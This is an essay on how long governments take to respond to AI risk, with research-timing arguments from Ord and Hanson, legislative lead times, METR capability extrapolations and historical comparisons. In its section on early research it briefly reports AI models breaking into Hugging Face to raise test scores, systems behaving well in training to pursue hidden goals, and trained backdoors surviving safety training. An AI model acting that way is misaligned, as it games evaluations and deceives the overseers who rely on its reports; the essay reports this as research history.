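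How long AI risk took to get attention depends on where one starts counting. The Bletchley summit came 20 years after MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003, and California's SB 53 took effect after 23 years. The delay is much shorter if counted from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016 or from ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Government act | Attention level | Since 2003 | Since June 2016 | Since ChatGPT |
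|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, October 2016 | Mention, against | 13 years | 4 months | Came earlier |
| UK *National AI Strategy*, September 2021 | Stated priority | 18 years | 5 years | Came earlier |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Binding rule, since revoked | 20 years | 7 years | 11 months |
| Bletchley summit and first safety institutes, November 2023 | Stated priority, money and staff | 20 years | 7 years | 11 months |
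| SB 53, January 2026 | Binding rule | 23 years | 9½ years | 3 years |
| US directive against two models, June 2026 | Restraint at real cost, disputable | 23 years | 10 years | 3½ years |

Governments can't fairly be blamed for all 23 years, because the 2003 warning came from a tiny charity and officials had no system to inspect. Still, a wait that long is the right one to expect when only a few specialists can see the danger, as with the hidden problems Wei Dai worries about. One to three years is a better guess when a product has already made the danger obvious to everyone. The United States still has no federal statute on frontier AI.

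### Ord on what to do first

The long lags are a reason to begin work before governments care, but they don't show which work to begin. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that whether to start early depends on the kind of work.

Ord's argument for delay is that people see what is needed less clearly the further ahead they look. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that AI was not the main danger, that another part of the problem mattered more, or that the industry would have done the work anyway. Better tools might also have made the work easier later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

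Other work is more valuable when done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it finds out soon. Training and better organization help for longer the earlier they come. Recruits bring in more recruits, so Ord thought an hour spent building the movement could well produce a hundred hours of labour later. Money and political influence also keep their value, because their owners can use them against whichever danger proves most important.

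Ord drew on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most specialized research for later decades. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether the danger is real, gives the subject academic standing, or helps raise funds.

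He was least certain about serial depth, meaning the number of steps that people have to take one after another. Builders cannot start on the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. A simple formula shows why this matters. If a project needs S years of steps in sequence, plus W person-years of work that people can share out, then n people finish it in S + W/n years. Take a project with 8 years of sequential steps and 200 person-years of divisible work:

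| People | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18 |
| 200 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 8.1 |

A government that becomes worried late can hire two thousand people, but it can't recover the eight years it lost. Ord noted that examples from business suggested delays of a couple of years at most. If alignment is like that, a large, late increase in funding could make up for most of the lost time, but not if alignment requires a long chain of discoveries, each building on the last. Ord left this question open, though it is probably the most important disagreement about when to start.

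### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, the economist who had debated Yudkowsky in 2011, wanted to postpone nearly all of the work. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that people will know more about AI later and that money saved now will have grown by then. He also thought useful work on preventing problems usually starts from concrete designs rather than abstract descriptions of a system nobody has built.

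Asya Bergal, one of Hanson's interviewers, suggested that people could at least build up a field of researchers while they waited. Hanson asked her to imagine people in the year 1000 working on nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought a field should be built just before people need it, and that building one "way in advance is crazy".

Hanson accepted an exception for AI that appeared suddenly, fully formed and beyond anyone's influence. People would have to act before it arrived, and since they could not know the date, they would have to start at once. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated the chance of this, because innovation mostly consists of many small improvements. As an example, he pointed to the speed of the best locomotives, which had risen fairly smoothly since about 1800.

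The chance that human-level AI arrives soon depends heavily on how smooth progress is. Suppose the average wait for it is 200 years. If it depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, the chance is 1 in 200 next year and about 5% within ten years. If it depends on thousands of small steps, most of which nobody has taken, the chance within ten years is practically zero. Hanson believed the second description and thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several.

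Hanson was right to expect fairly smooth progress but badly wrong about how far away advanced AI was. In 2019 he was reassured that experienced AI researchers would, he said, pretty uniformly deny being close to it. ChatGPT came out three years later, and by 2026 models were doing most of the coding at the leading AI companies. In June 2022 Hanson had returned to the subject in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* and observed that others in the debate seemed not to have engaged with him for years.

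Hanson was wrong about dates, but his rule for when to start a research field still holds. Under that rule, people should start building a field when the time this takes is about equal to the time left before they need it. Officials began asking for advice in 2023, and a young field needs several years to train people and find out which of its ideas work, so the mid-2010s were about the right time to start. Hanson gave the opposite advice only because he thought a century remained.

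Ord's timetable had a milder form of the same error. ChatGPT appeared before the end of the decade he had set aside for groundwork. People who followed his timetable closely would have entered 2023 with money, colleagues and contacts but little specialized research. The right time to switch from groundwork to research depends on when the danger will arrive, so anyone using his plan has to keep revising their estimate of that date.

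### Which early research lasted

Alignment research from before 2020 is a test of both arguments, because the researchers did not know that the leading systems would be large language models. Some of their work is now used daily, while some has almost disappeared from the laboratories.

The early work that has most clearly lasted is the 2017 method of training a system on people's choices between pairs of its attempts. Its inventors tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, and a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from a few hundred comparisons. The method carried over to language models because it works the same way whether people are comparing backflips or paragraphs. Developers have since added other techniques, including feedback from AI models, but they still use the basic idea of learning from comparisons.

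The study of what happens inside neural networks also moved from image recognition to language models. Researchers at Google and later OpenAI had looked for the parts of image-recognition networks that respond to curves, fur or dogs' heads, and some of them then looked for comparable features in language models. They needed new techniques, but they already had a research programme and some experience with misleading results.

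Some early descriptions of how AI systems fail remained useful years later. By the time OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to raise their test scores, researchers had been calling such behaviour reward hacking for a decade, since *Concrete Problems*. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a more abstract paper from 2019, argued that a system might behave well during training in order to pursue a different goal later. Evan Hubinger and his co-authors had no example of such a system. In 2024 Hubinger and others at Anthropic deliberately trained language models to have hidden bad behaviour and found that ordinary safety training often failed to remove it.

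In 1993, Vinge dismissed confining an AI as hopeless if its mind was much faster than a human's. Confinement is now routine engineering. OpenAI, for example, trains its most capable models without live access to the internet. But no one has tried confinement on the kind of mind Vinge described.

Research on avoiding side effects, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase, fared worse. Before 2020, several researchers tried to define a penalty for side effects, and they tested their formulas mostly in small grid simulations. Developers have made little use of the formulas, and language models learn from human writing that people mind broken vases. A model can learn this and still act without regard for it, so the underlying problem remains.

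MIRI's mathematical work on ideal reasoners is the largest example of research that became less relevant with the rise of language models. One problem it covered was how an agent with limited computing power should assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by MIRI researchers, gave an impressive answer, but no leading laboratory is known to use it to train or check its models. The work could become useful again if a different kind of AI replaces language models, as Steven Byrnes expects.

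This evidence supports Hanson fairly well. The methods that lasted mostly came from people working with real neural networks, which were the right technology even though the particular systems changed. But the 2019 paper is a counterexample, because it described a danger in systems nobody had yet built and gave experimenters something to look for five years later. They would not have had that preparation if researchers had waited for a concrete design.

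Ord's exceptions also hold up. *Concrete Problems* may have done more good by making safety research respectable than by solving any of its five problems. Ord's guess that specific research would lose nine-tenths of its value is harder to check, because research that stayed useful is easier to remember than research that didn't, and nobody has checked which of all the safety papers from the 2010s developers still use. Even that check would cover only today's models. If alignment becomes a different problem once AI is far more intelligent than people, some of the research that is still useful now will stop working too.

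### From proposal to binding rule

Rules have more predictable lead times than research, since legislatures record their dates. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, four years and three months later. The duties themselves took only about two years to go from the legislators' 2023 drafts into force, because a suitable bill was already before the legislature when ChatGPT made them seem necessary.

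California was much faster. Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect less than a year later. The whole effort took just under two years, counting from February 2024, when he introduced SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gave legislators a set of principles, with the motto "trust but verify," while they were considering SB 53.

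California required less, which explains part of the difference. CSIS found that the European rules cover more models, more kinds of risk and more harms than any American state law. A company can largely comply with a disclosure law by writing down what it already does, so it has less reason to spend years fighting it.

Campaigners for larger reforms expect to wait longer. In a 2022 reply to Nate Soares, a researcher on institutional reform wrote that activists outside effective altruism consider 6 to 10 years normal for significant legislation and expect many failures along the way. The researcher's example was an eight-year, $100 million campaign to let Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, negotiate drug prices. Congress passed the law in August 2022, but the first negotiated prices did not apply until January 2026.

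American politicians began to take an interest in 2023, so a lag of 6 to 10 years would put a major law on frontier AI between 2029 and 2033. Longterm Wiki's rule of thumb is longer, at 10 to 25 years from a technology's emergence to effective regulation. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, thought well-considered international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to develop.

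Averages like these can mislead. In a post asking whether major AI legislation would pass before 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation argued that Congress does little for long periods and then a lot at once, so its recent record is a poor guide to what it would do in a crisis. No major AI law passed before 2025, but the argument is sound. In 2008 Congress authorized $700 billion to rescue the banks 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. A planner should therefore expect Congress to take either several years or a few weeks, rather than the average of the two.

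A law passed in weeks can only be as good as the ideas available when the crisis starts. Bostrom and colleagues wrote that governments can fail when technology changes very quickly by rushing through a bad rule or letting a good one go out of date. Having a draft ready makes a bad rushed rule less likely, but it doesn't keep a good rule from going out of date, which has become a more pressing problem as AI development has sped up.

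### Eighteen months, or five doublings

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on tasks largely about software are doubling about every 3.6 months.

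Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law. If AI models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, becoming 32 times as long. The best public models in November 2026 had horizons of up to 27 hours, which would grow to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

The actual wait would be longer, because Congress has to pass the bill first. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office published only an outline on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the discussion draft followed within about two weeks. If Congress took a year to pass the bill, most measures would start after 30 months. At the same rate, the horizon would have grown more than 300-fold by then.

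Small changes in the doubling time have large effects on such figures. METR's original study found a doubling every six to seven months over the long run, and at that pace 18 months would bring only a six- to eightfold increase. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months, the 32-fold increase could be as small as 23-fold or as large as 47-fold.

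The current rate may also not last. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, which examined earlier METR results, found that four growth curves fit them equally well but gave very different forecasts. Some of the curves speed up and one levels off. An eighteen-month extrapolation is short compared with the decades that people often forecast, but it still includes five doublings that have not happened.

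A 32-fold increase in the time horizon does not make a model 32 times as useful or dangerous. METR (2026) warned in January that doubling the horizon does not double how much work AI can automate, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Horizons also vary by activity. At that time they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, and one leading model could manage only about two minutes' worth of making coffee. Very long tasks are a further problem because people usually do them together, while METR's tasks are self-contained.

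AI seems to handle shorter tasks in companies' own work than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of task length with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would not affect the calculation, because five doublings multiply any starting horizon by 32. A more serious problem for the calculation is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

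AI models are particularly weak at judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A regulator worried mainly about AI-run research might therefore have more time than the software figures suggest, while one worried about hacking, which is software work, might have less.

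The calculation shows how quickly a rule can become outdated, though it doesn't predict when a catastrophe would happen. If legislators list dangerous abilities in a law that takes effect 18 months later, the list will describe models that are several generations old by then. A law that requires a regulator to test whatever companies have built will stay relevant longer. The SAFE AI Act mostly takes this second approach, and Hashim and colleagues note that the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The bill also includes a power to limit how fast capabilities grow. If this lengthened the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7, capabilities would grow sixfold instead of 32-fold during the 18-month delay before a later rule took effect.

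### Ozone, genes, asteroids and carbon

Response lags for other dangers have varied widely. The table gives the time from an early, clear warning to the first binding national rule, or one of the first.

| Danger | Warning | Binding rule | Lag | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974, scientists' letter asking for a halt to some experiments | 1976, US guidelines for government-funded laboratories | 2 years | Officials relaxed the rules from 1978 |
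| Ozone depletion | 1974, paper by Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland | 1978, US ban on most spray cans using the gases | 4 years | Montreal Protocol in force in 1989 |
| Asteroid impact | 1980, paper blaming an asteroid for the dinosaurs' extinction | 2005, US law ordering NASA to search for asteroids | 25 years | NASA missed the 2020 deadline, and tested deflection in 2022 |
| Climate change | 1965, report by President Johnson's science advisers | 1990, Finland's carbon tax | 25 years | Kyoto Protocol in force in 2005, without the United States |

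Recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms, drew the quickest response because the people raising the alarm were doing the experiments. In a July 1974 letter, they asked colleagues to stop, and researchers observed the moratorium until scientists agreed on safety measures at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The National Institutes of Health then made these measures conditions of its grants, which required no new law. The rules did not cover private companies, and bills to include them failed in Congress. Some of the people building AI have also warned about it, but its funding comes from investors who attach no such conditions.

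Ozone is the more encouraging comparison, because governments restricted the gases that damaged it even though they were profitable. A small number of chemical companies made them, American agencies already had the power to ban them, and deodorant manufacturers could switch to another propellant or a pump. Replacing the gases in refrigerators and air conditioners was harder than banning them in spray cans, and developed countries did not phase out the main gases until 1996, 22 years after the warning. The AI laws that passed quickly resemble the spray-can ban because companies can obey them at little cost, but nobody has yet found an equally profitable substitute for more capable models.

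British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had fully established what caused the hole. Governments can therefore act on incomplete evidence if the cost is bearable. They had better evidence of climate change for longer, but the remedy affected nearly every industry and household.

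The search for dangerous asteroids shows that low cost and a lack of opponents are not enough to ensure early action. No company profits from an impact, and a telescope survey is cheap by the standards of space programmes, but officials had no deadline, so they could always put the search off. It became a serious priority only when a comet struck Jupiter in 1994, in full view of the world's telescopes, and NASA adopted its first formal target four years later.

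These four dangers are not a fair sample. People still talk about them because the response was a famous success or a famous struggle. Warnings that everyone ignored, and dangers that never materialized, are much less likely to appear on such a list. Adding just one more case, leaded petrol, raises the average lag in the table from 14 years to 21. American health officials held a conference on its dangers in 1925, after several refinery workers had died, but the federal government did not order a reduction in lead until 1973, 48 years later.

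The starting dates are also a matter of judgment. Counting from 1896, when Svante Arrhenius calculated that burning coal would warm the planet, would add 69 years to the lag for climate change. But he expected the warming to be pleasant, so his calculation was hardly a warning.
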